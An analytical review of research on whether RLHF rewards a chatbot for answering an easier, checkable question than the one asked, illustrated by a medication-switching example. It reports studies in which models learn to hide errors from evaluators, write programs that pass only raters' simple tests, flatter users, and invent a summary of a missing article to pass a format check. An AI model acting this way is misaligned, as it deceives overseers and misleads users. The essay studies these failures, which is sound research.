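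Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how training proceeds under such error-prone verdicts. They study a common method that samples several replies to a prompt and rewards each one by how many standard deviations it scores above the group's average. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the share of right answers that the evaluator approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves (the false positive rate). While this difference is positive, right answers gradually displace wrong ones, and errors in the verdicts only slow this down. When it is negative, training makes the model worse. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupting the verdicts, and accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

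The difference is 0.1 for the son's question and 0.7 for the dose. If the chatbot started with a 40% error rate on both, under their formula it would improve about seven times as fast on doses. A weak signal favours substitution only indirectly. The advice about changing drugs stays roughly as accurate as it was while the doses improve, which widens the difference in accuracy that leads approval to reward substitution.

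Other training runs suggest that models can tolerate a lot of random error in the verdicts. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak unit-test score of 0.892 when the verdicts had false positive and false negative rates of 5%, and 0.851 when both rates were 40%. Each setting used one random seed, so small differences mean little.

Rad and colleagues' reassuring result about error-prone verdicts, however, assumes that raters treat all wrong answers alike, and here they don't. A dosing reply is a wrong answer to the son's question, but when 30% of switches are noticed, the rater approves it 64% of the time, compared with 60% for a correct answer. Once dosing replies make up about three quarters of the wrong answers, the difference that the result relies on turns negative.

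The approval calculation also leaves out the fact that a reward model learns only which replies raters prefer to others for the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Raters' confidence about doses when someone asks for a dose therefore doesn't matter directly. Substitution is rewarded only if raters prefer a dosing reply to a reply about changing drugs when both respond to the son's prompt. Seeing the two side by side probably makes the switch easier to notice.

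A few firm rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose the dosing reply wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but in the tenth pair the switch is so obvious that the reply wins only 1% of the time. The reply wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the analysis by Shapira and colleagues implies that it would become less common under weak training.

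### Paying for what an employer can measure

Economists have analyzed a closely related problem among employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In their model, a worker divides his attention among several tasks and is paid a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to his measured performance. The more attention he gives one task, the harder it is to attend to the others. One example is a contractor remodeling a home. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her if he neglects these entirely. Without a bonus, the contractor is still willing to do a certain amount of work,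 and he doesn't mind how he divides it. With any bonus for finishing on time, he puts all of his attention into speed. The best contract of this form therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this idea to the rewards that designers give AI systems. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but has trouble rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. The dosing reply is similar to teaching to the test. A developer can't copy the fixed wage, because a model that gets the same reward for every reply learns nothing. The nearest equivalents are to increase β or to leave questions that raters can't judge out of approval training. The second resembles another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's recommendations, to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones into separate jobs.

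The comparison is limited because the worker in the economic model has preferences about effort and risk and chooses how to spend limited attention, whereas a chatbot doesn't save itself work by giving the dose. Teaching basic skills is also part of a teacher's job, but nobody asked the chatbot for the dose. The economic model therefore has no counterpart to a rater who notices the switch and rejects the reply, and the result of the approval calculation depends on that rater.

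*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the multitask model to AI evaluation. The agent acts as if it gave partial weight λ to the evaluator's rewards and the remaining 1 − λ to what the designer wants. A quality that the evaluation doesn't cover therefore keeps only 1 − λ of its true weight. If λ is 0.5 and raters never check whether a reply addresses the question, the agent gives addressing the question half the weight it should. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses. Their proof assumes that the AI divides a fixed budget of effort among separate qualities, and they leave experiments to future work.

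They also conjecture that more capable agents produce more complex outputs, which are harder to evaluate, and that beyond some level of capability an agent gains by making its outputs even harder to evaluate. In the approval calculation, by contrast, a strong model moves towards what the rater can check. The two differ because the calculation keeps the rater's error rates fixed, while the conjecture has them worsen as the agent becomes more capable. Both could be right about the same model, which might choose an easily checked topic and then write about it too densely for anyone to follow. Programs have been observed to become less readable after training, which would fit the conjecture but would also fit a weak model moving towards what the rater can't check.

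### Judging from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a human evaluator who sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever looks best given that belief. Standard training then maximizes how good the AI's behavior looks to the evaluator rather than how good it is.

In one of their examples, an AI has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator reads only the log. The second installation may fail. The AI can run a command that hides any error message, and the evaluator can't tell a hidden failure from an installation the AI never attempted. If she considers a hidden failure unlikely, the AI learns in training to hide errors. In simulations, the AI stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. This level is like the 40% threshold for noticed switches, since hiding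 errors is rewarded until the evaluator is suspicious enough.

Lang and colleagues define two failures. In deceptive inflation, the AI's behavior looks better than before and the evaluator overestimates its value by more. In overjustification, she underestimates its value by less, but the true value falls, because the AI gave up something useful to make a good impression. An example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if training for appearances leads to behavior that isn't truly the best, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is that

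apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

Moving from the behavior that is actually best to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value. The left side grows, so overestimation has grown or underestimation has shrunk.

In the son's case, we can score a right answer to his question as 1 and anything else as 0, and treat the rater's chance of approving as her estimate of that value. With direct replies, the true value averages 0.6, overestimation 0.20 and underestimation 0.24. If the chatbot always gives the dose, the true value is 0, overestimation is 0.64 and underestimation is 0. This meets the formal definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification, but only deceptive inflation fits in the ordinary sense. A more natural case of overjustification would be a reply that addresses the change but spends most of its length on trial results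 the rater can look up, so that the son misses the advice.

The theorem assumes that a single evaluator with stable values makes unlimited comparisons, and that what happened fully determines what she sees. It also doesn't predict which question a model will choose. A partial view can explain why the son's rater can't tell good advice about changing drugs from bad, but not why she overlooks that a dose isn't such advice, because she can see both the prompt and the reply. Explaining that oversight requires something like the inattention of Rogers and Norton's debate audience.

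The evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model also doesn't know how the AI tends to behave. They point out that if she knew exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, the gap between apparent and true value would disappear. Real raters may learn some of the AI's tendencies. After seeing a few dozen replies about dosing to questions about changing drugs, they might start checking whether the AI had answered a different question. Once they noticed about 40% of cases, substitution would no longer increase approval. A reward model that a developer fitted to earlier comparisons and then froze can't learn this way.

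## What human raters and reward models respond to

The approval calculation assumed that the rater noticed only 30% of switches to dosing. Studies of real raters and reward models can test such assumptions before anyone trains a chatbot on their verdicts. These studies provide evidence on whether the training signal would reward substitution, which link 3 (the cause) requires. They provide less evidence on link 2, because they mostly record which answers evaluators favoured and not how sure the evaluators were.

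### Votes without a settled opinion

A rater with no view on whether a frail 84-year-old should change drugs still has to pick one of two replies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded preferences arise this way. Some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive.

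These problems would affect ratings of replies to the son's question differently. Non-attitudes would split the votes on advice about changing drugs, which weakens the signal but doesn't favour the dosing reply. Constructed preferences could favour it, because a dose that matches the label gives undecided raters a definite reason to choose it. A rater who took "helpful" to mean "accurate" would approve the dosing reply without having overlooked anything.

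Much of the support for this argument comes from older research unrelated to AI. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later survey researchers found that adding a "don't know" option greatly changes the spread of answers. People also choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate.

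Ghafouri and colleagues newly analyze two datasets of AI annotation. In one, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. They found 683 cases in which one person scored two nearly identical items, and in 136 (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those 136, the prompt and the reply were exactly the same. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same greeting in reply to "Hello".

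The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. This doesn't show how common either is, because they had selected the 44 for being inconsistent. The classification also depended partly on whether the content seemed to offer any basis for a preference, so, unsurprisingly, they classified all the inconsistent scores for generic content as non-attitudes.

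In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. These errors didn't cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

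The AI data therefore support the claims about non-attitudes and constructed preferences, at least for small talk and judgments of harm, though Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. The claim that raters understand the question differently still rests on survey research. Checking raters for consistency can't test it, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "accurate" is consistent. Yet this is the problem most like approving the dosing reply because the dose is right.

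### What raters miss and what they catch

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which faults affect raters' overall scores in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. Crowdworkers gave scores from 1 to 5 to 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group marked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

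This fits the idea that raters give more weight to faults they can easily see. But they may simply mind a refusal more than a wrong detail.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers checked 300 for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased, and that the causation behind the correlation could run in either direction.

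A chatbot can also win approval by being assertive, without switching questions as the hypothesis describes. It can tell the son firmly, and perhaps wrongly, that his mother should switch. If raters accept that, the model has less to gain from giving him a dose instead. The low scores for refusals and cautious texts matter more for link 4 (non-disclosure). A reply in which the chatbot admits it can't judge the switch partly resembles both, so raters might mark it down even if it also gives a correct dose. Hosking and colleagues didn't test such partial answers.

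Their attention check provides evidence against the hypothesis. They included some texts that the same model had written for a different input, and raters scored these lower than the other text in the pair more than 97% of the time. Assertive writing also made no significant difference to whether raters judged a text relevant.

So raters do notice when a reply belongs to another prompt entirely. The dosing reply is much closer to the question asked, and Rogers and Norton's debate audience tended to forgive answers like that. Raters would probably notice the switch to dosing at most 97% of the time. The raters also marked the misplaced texts as less factual, even though a text's facts don't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and that it influences their more specific judgments. If so, a rater impressed by a correct dose might also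 overrate the reply's relevance.

More recent studies have found related biases in reward models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, examined Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. They wrote prompts about plausible but made-up events and had other language models add specific invented details to the replies. The details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, preferred the replies containing them only 15.6% of the time. A reward model like this could favour the dosing reply for being specific, but it could equally favour a reply about switching that cited an invented trial.

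In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a much smaller reward model before and after training on hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic of human choices between replies. Training on these choices made the model less sensitive to eloquence. Before training, eloquent text scored 1.40 points higher than otherwise similar text. After training, the difference was 0.81 points, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2.

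The trained reward model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements probably come from noisy human labels. A separate language model agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times.

### Agreement and clarifying questions

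The influential paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed the same human choices, using the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf. The researchers had a language model describe pairs of replies using 23 features, then used a statistical model to find which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive.

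Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable replies. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored how far each reply validated the user's claims. In hh-rlhf, the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

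Agreeing with the user is also often correct. In hh-rlhf, the difference was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but only 3.4 when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For those invalid claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results don't contradict Sharma and colleagues, who estimated the effect of agreement with other features held constant, but they make it hard to argue that human raters in general want flattery.

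For question substitution, the differences between datasets matter more than the averages. On Chatbot Arena, the son would rate the replies to his own question. Compared with a crowdworker, he would probably notice more often that he still didn't know whether his mother should switch, but he might also be more pleased by a reply that agreed with him. How often raters notice that a reply answers a different question is therefore likely to depend on who they are and what their instructions say.

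Raters may also penalize a model for asking what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this is why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Raters usually judge a reply before the conversation continues, so they can't see whether a clarifying question leads to a better answer. The researchers proposed judging replies by the answers they lead to in later turns. If they are right, ordinary ratings would encourage a model to answer "What about apixaban for Mum at her age?" with a dose instead of asking whether the son meant the dose or switching drugs.

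### Which questions get labels

Ghafouri and colleagues note that developers commonly filter out items on which raters disagree, or give them less weight. Suppose a developer kept only the pairs on which at least 70% of raters agreed. Pairs of replies about dosing that split raters 90 to 10 would stay in the data, but pairs about changing drugs that split them 60 to 40 would be dropped. The reward model would then have to score advice about changing drugs by generalizing from other prompts.

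Filtering out questions that raters disagree about would reduce the share of labels on hard questions only if raters disagree about them more than about easy ones. Raters also disagree because their values differ, so the filter would remove some controversial questions that are easy to understand. To measure the effect, researchers would need to count discarded and skipped items by how hard they were to judge.

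Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, which makes sense for a rater who scores the same greeting 10 and 100. But this could have the same side effect. If raters mostly lack opinions on questions they can't judge, it would remove labels from those questions. More knowledgeable raters would be a better solution there.

### Whether reward models use the question

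A reward model receives the prompt along with the reply, but its training doesn't force it to use the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that each pair of replies usually appears in the training data with only one prompt, so a reward model can learn to score the preferred reply higher by looking at the replies alone.

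They split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = prompt-related reward(x, y) + prompt-free reward(y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. To find the prompt-free part of the gap between two replies, they look for the number g at which

average over prompts of σ(reward gap − g) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce those two replies. Subtracting g leaves a reward that favours neither reply under this weighted average.

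Suppose the dosing reply beats advice about changing drugs by 3 points when someone asks for a dose and loses by 1 point when someone asks about changing. If both prompts are equally likely, g, the average lead, is 1, and the prompt raises or lowers the lead by 2. This reward model scores the dosing reply higher on average but still ranks the right reply first for the son's question about changing drugs. If the dosing reply instead led by 3 points on one prompt and by 2 on the other, g would be 2.5, the prompt would shift the lead by only half a point, and the dosing reply would win on both prompts.

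As concluded earlier, raters' confidence about doses when someone asks for one doesn't directly affect their votes on the son's question. But a reward model whose score depends largely on the reply, regardless of the prompt, could learn from dosing prompts that exact replies matching the drug label are good, and then favor such replies when the prompt is about changing drugs.

Mao and colleagues found signs that a large part of the reward given by one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, doesn't depend on the prompt. They took pairs of replies from the model's training data and swapped in other prompts. The gaps in reward between the paired replies stayed centred on their original values. This is striking but not conclusive, because after most swaps neither reply would answer the new prompt, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

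In a second experiment, the preferred reply depended on the prompt. The researchers copied some of the training pairs, reversed the preference, and justified the reversal by adding a request for the longest or shortest possible reply to the prompt. A small reward model trained on this mixture largely ignored the difference between the prompts and came to favour the replies that people had originally rejected. Its average accuracy on the original RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for one trained only on unaltered data. Prioritizing training pairs with a small prompt-free gap raised accuracy with the mixture to 51.6%, so the problem is at least partly fixable.

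Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and the reward model picked one. The researchers repeated this with the problem removed from the reward model's input, and again with a different problem in its place. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of problems when the reward model chose from eight solutions.

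| Reward model | Accuracy without selection | Correct problem | No problem | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama-based, scores whole solutions | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama-based, scores each step | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions mainly on coherence and that the problem matters little. In support of this, all four reward models kept more than half of their benefit without the problem, though a written solution often reveals the problem. When given the wrong problem, three of the four lost all of their benefit, so they must have used the problem when they had it. These reward models were also trained on correctness labels rather than human preferences, so they may rely more on the problem than a chatbot's reward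 model does.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reward model scores a reply that answers the question above one that drifts away from it, a comparison that neither swapping experiment included. They took replies that people had preferred and had a language model write two longer versions of each reply. One stayed on topic, while the other was polite and fluent but drifted slightly from the user's question. On helpfulness prompts, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance.

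This test comes closest to the son's case, and the result is discouraging. If a reward model scores slightly off-topic replies as highly as on-topic ones, then other features of a reply, such as an exact dose, can decide the score. Still, the language model may have made the drifting versions more appealing in some other way, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often people would have preferred the on-topic version.

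Tests of their proposed fix suggest why the reward model was poor at detecting drift. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the reply, assuming this would be easier when the reply addressed the prompt. Adding the reconstruction error to the reward model's training raised its success on the drift test to 64.2%. But the decoder was no better than chance at identifying which replies people had preferred (48.7%, where chance is 50%). In ordinary preference data, the preferred reply may rarely be the one that sticks more closely to the question, so the reward model would have few examples from which to learn that drift is bad.

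However, the fix lowered accuracy on safety prompts from 89.7% to 88.2%. Lu and colleagues point out that a proper refusal can look off-topic, so a reward for staying close to the prompt can discourage one.

### Isolating one attribute with RATE

Unintended changes can distort any test that uses rewritten replies. If a language model turns a reply about switching drugs into one about dosing, it may also correct the spelling and tidy the layout. A higher score for the new version might then have nothing to do with which question it answers.

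Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. For the son's question, the procedure would be to:

1. Take a reply about changing drugs.
2. Have a language model rewrite it to give the dose and change nothing else.
3. Have the language model rewrite the result so that it is about changing drugs again.
4. Subtract the score of the first rewrite from the score of the second, and average the difference over many replies.

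The comparison uses two rewritten versions and excludes the original reply, so the corrections the rewriter usually makes should cancel out.

One of their tests checked whether starting a film review with a vowel changed its score, which it shouldn't. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When the language model rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When the language model then restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero.

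Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found that length and complexity had much smaller effects than simple comparisons of existing replies had suggested. Some published estimates of bias may therefore be too large. The drift test by Lu and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because both versions they compared were rewrites.

The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute under study. Both assumptions are doubtful for question substitution. Rewriting a reply that gives a dose into one that advises on changing drugs requires adding new facts and probably a more tentative tone, whereas the reverse rewrite removes them. A narrower attribute would suit the method better, such as whether a reply that gives the dose also recommends whether to switch drugs.

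### From scores to behavior

Even an accurate estimate of a reward model's bias would not settle link 3. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained on its scores.

Lu and colleagues used two reward models, an ordinary one and an improved one, to pick the best of eight replies to each prompt. The improved model was clearly better at penalizing drift, but the replies picked by each model beat GPT-4's equally often, 40.99% of the time. After an adjustment for length, the figures were 49.9% for the improved model and 48.3% for the ordinary one. One possible reason is that few of the eight replies drifted.

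The odds rule also implies that a bias has no effect if the chatbot never produces what the bias favours. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often gives a higher score to a reply with three spaces between the words, which wouldn't matter for a chatbot that never writes this way. Indifference to drift would do no harm to answers to the son's question if the chatbot already addressed the switch every time.

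## Training experiments that compare models before and after optimization

A reward model's blind spots matter only if training on its scores changes how a model behaves. The experiments below concern that step (link 3). They measured whether answers were correct, whether people approved of them or whose preferences they followed, but none measured which question an answer addressed. They can therefore show that optimizing for approval changes answers in ways evaluators miss, but not that it changes which question the model answers.

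### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people that it has done the task well. (This is not the team that studied vague queries, also led by a Wen.) For reading comprehension, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) by choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one and arguing for its choice. For programming, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on set inputs and check its output.

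The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. The task-specific one was fitted to people's verdicts on arguments about the reading questions, and the general one to votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters check programs. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and used simple inputs, so a program was rewarded if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

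The raters were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial round, including some who accepted any argument the model produced. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question, with the passage in front of them. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own inputs. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They gave their confidence that each answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

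| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved under any of the three rewards. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on items that both versions of the model got wrong, so its rise means wrong answers had become more convincing. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

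Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' extra errors after RLHF. They used the full three minutes to judge reading-comprehension answers from both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, made more errors on the trained model, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible raters.

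A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. In it, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, raters often chose "unsure", because this training had not taught the model to explain its answers convincingly.

The confidence ratings are harder to use. After RLHF, raters gave 100% confidence to more wrong reading answers and 75% confidence to more wrong programs, but the pay for judging programs encouraged overstatement. A rater earned $9 for being certain and right, $1 for being certain and wrong, and $2 for saying she was unsure. A rater with no idea whether a program worked would have averaged $5 by claiming certainty. Wen and colleagues chose this scheme to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities. A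 bigger problem for link 2 is that nobody asked the raters how sure they would have been about an answer to a neighbouring question.

### Programs that pass the simplest tests

The model had almost no chance to answer a different question in the reading task, because it had to pick one of two given answers. The programming task tests the hypothesis more directly, because the researchers based its reward on what raters check.

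Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed the first test that a rater wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The starting model's program was clearly structured, and the rater could find the mistake by reading it.

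In effect, the model was rewarded for writing a program that handles simple inputs, which is an easier problem than the one in the prompt. It improved at the easier problem without improving much at the original. The output was just a program, with no indication to the rater of which problem it solved.

It is debatable whether this is question substitution. A competent reader would probably call such a program a faulty solution to the intended problem, because it does attempt that problem, whereas the dosing reply makes no attempt at the son's question. After training, incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own simple tests. The approval calculation predicted drift either towards what an evaluator can check or away from it, depending on the model's accuracy. Here training seems to have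 done both, producing programs that did well on the checks raters ran but were harder to check by reading.

### Stories that the model couldn't read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs may explain much of this result. When they reran the study's code for the reading task, a trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

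The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story length. For most questions, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. A model trained this way can't raise its reward by being right more often, so it can do so mainly by sounding more convincing.

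Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to a model that could take in longer texts and had it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. In the original study, accuracy had stayed at around 50%.

This objection is serious, but the rerun also has limits. It covered only one of the three settings and included no human raters. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers were still wrong, and those could have become more convincing, as wrong answers did in the original study. Nobody measured the false positive rate after the fix.

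The cut stories may not fully explain the problem either. When the critics cut the stories again but kept the new model and the reasoning step, accuracy was much lower than with full stories but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the new model, the reasoning step or both must have removed part of the original problem. The critics had a small computing budget and didn't test the two separately.

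Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming training. Its code had cut off the problem description in about 30% of cases, which could have produced some of the wrong programs. But the researchers write that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming effect.

Wen and colleagues replied that several popular training tools cut long texts short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had hidden the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. They still regard the result as unintended deception, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about what counts as intended. Their critics answer that the paper never mentions the cuts, and that judges in the earlier work it drew on had other information to help them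 judge.

The reply is more convincing for the reward model than for the model being trained. A hurried rater may well skip the story, but the model she is rating normally has access to it. If the model can't see the story, the study can't show what it would do when it could have earned approval honestly.

The reruns give no reason to doubt the human measurements, which showed that these raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. However, the reading results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model and its evaluator both have the documents they need. The programming result is better supported, because its reward came from a rule that the paper describes openly, and the known flaw affects a minority of problems.

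The flawed version may even be more relevant to the son's question, because a rater who has never seen his mother's blood test record is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. But if the chatbot hasn't seen the record either, it can't give good advice about switching, and it might reply about doses for that reason alone. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to withhold the story from the evaluator but not from the model. Chandna and colleagues either gave the story to both or withheld it from both, so their runs don't test that case.

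### Training for answers that are easy to check

Optimizing for what an evaluator can check sometimes helps the evaluator. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) is an early example. The researchers trained two models on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A stronger model, the prover, earned reward when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. The researchers alternated between training the two models so that the verifier learned to catch the prover's latest tricks.

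People with limited time checked the solutions. As the model's training went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Training only for correct answers, by contrast, made solutions harder to follow. This fits the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on correctness gave answers to reading questions that left raters unsure.

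The researchers had an answer key, so the helpful prover had to solve the assigned problem correctly and would have earned no reward for a clear solution to an easier one. The pressure to be checkable could only change how it wrote. The son's question has no answer key, so a model under the same pressure could explain its advice about switching more clearly, or it could give the dose instead. A reward for checkability alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

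### Automatic checks and invented summaries

Developers now also train models to reason with reinforcement learning, often using automatic checks on mathematics and code. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models, where the second model in each pair was produced by training the first in this way. They measured specification gaming (meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) in eight settings.

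All four trained models did this more often than their predecessors, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The researchers suggest the increase was larger in coding because so much of the training consisted of coding tasks.

In one setting, a model had to complete a list of tasks, each described in its own file. One file, which should have held an article to summarize, was empty. According to the prompt, the scoring program would only check that every task had an answer in roughly the right format. The researchers counted a model as gaming the specification if it submitted an answer for the empty file that passed this check, without mentioning that the description was missing. In one example they give, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

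This measure includes non-disclosure, so it is unusually relevant to link 4. But the task was impossible and the model invented an answer, so it did not replace a hard question with one that is easier to judge. In another setting, which is closer to substitution, models received a programming problem and a unit test that expected a wrong output. In the default version, they could decline to submit anything. A program that passed every test, including the wrong one, solved the problem set by the tests instead of the one in the description.

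The comparison supports link 3 only loosely. Some of the starting models struggled to get far enough in the more complicated settings to game anything, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. The training relied heavily on automatic checks, though some of the models also learned from reward models. A scoring program that checks formats gives a definite verdict on every question, so the results don't bear on link 2.

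### Following the grader

Training can leave a model with habits that happened to score well, but it could also produce a model that infers what its grader rewards and answers accordingly. A habit of giving doses would affect questions about medicines, whereas the second kind of model might answer a different question from the one asked even on topics that never came up in training.

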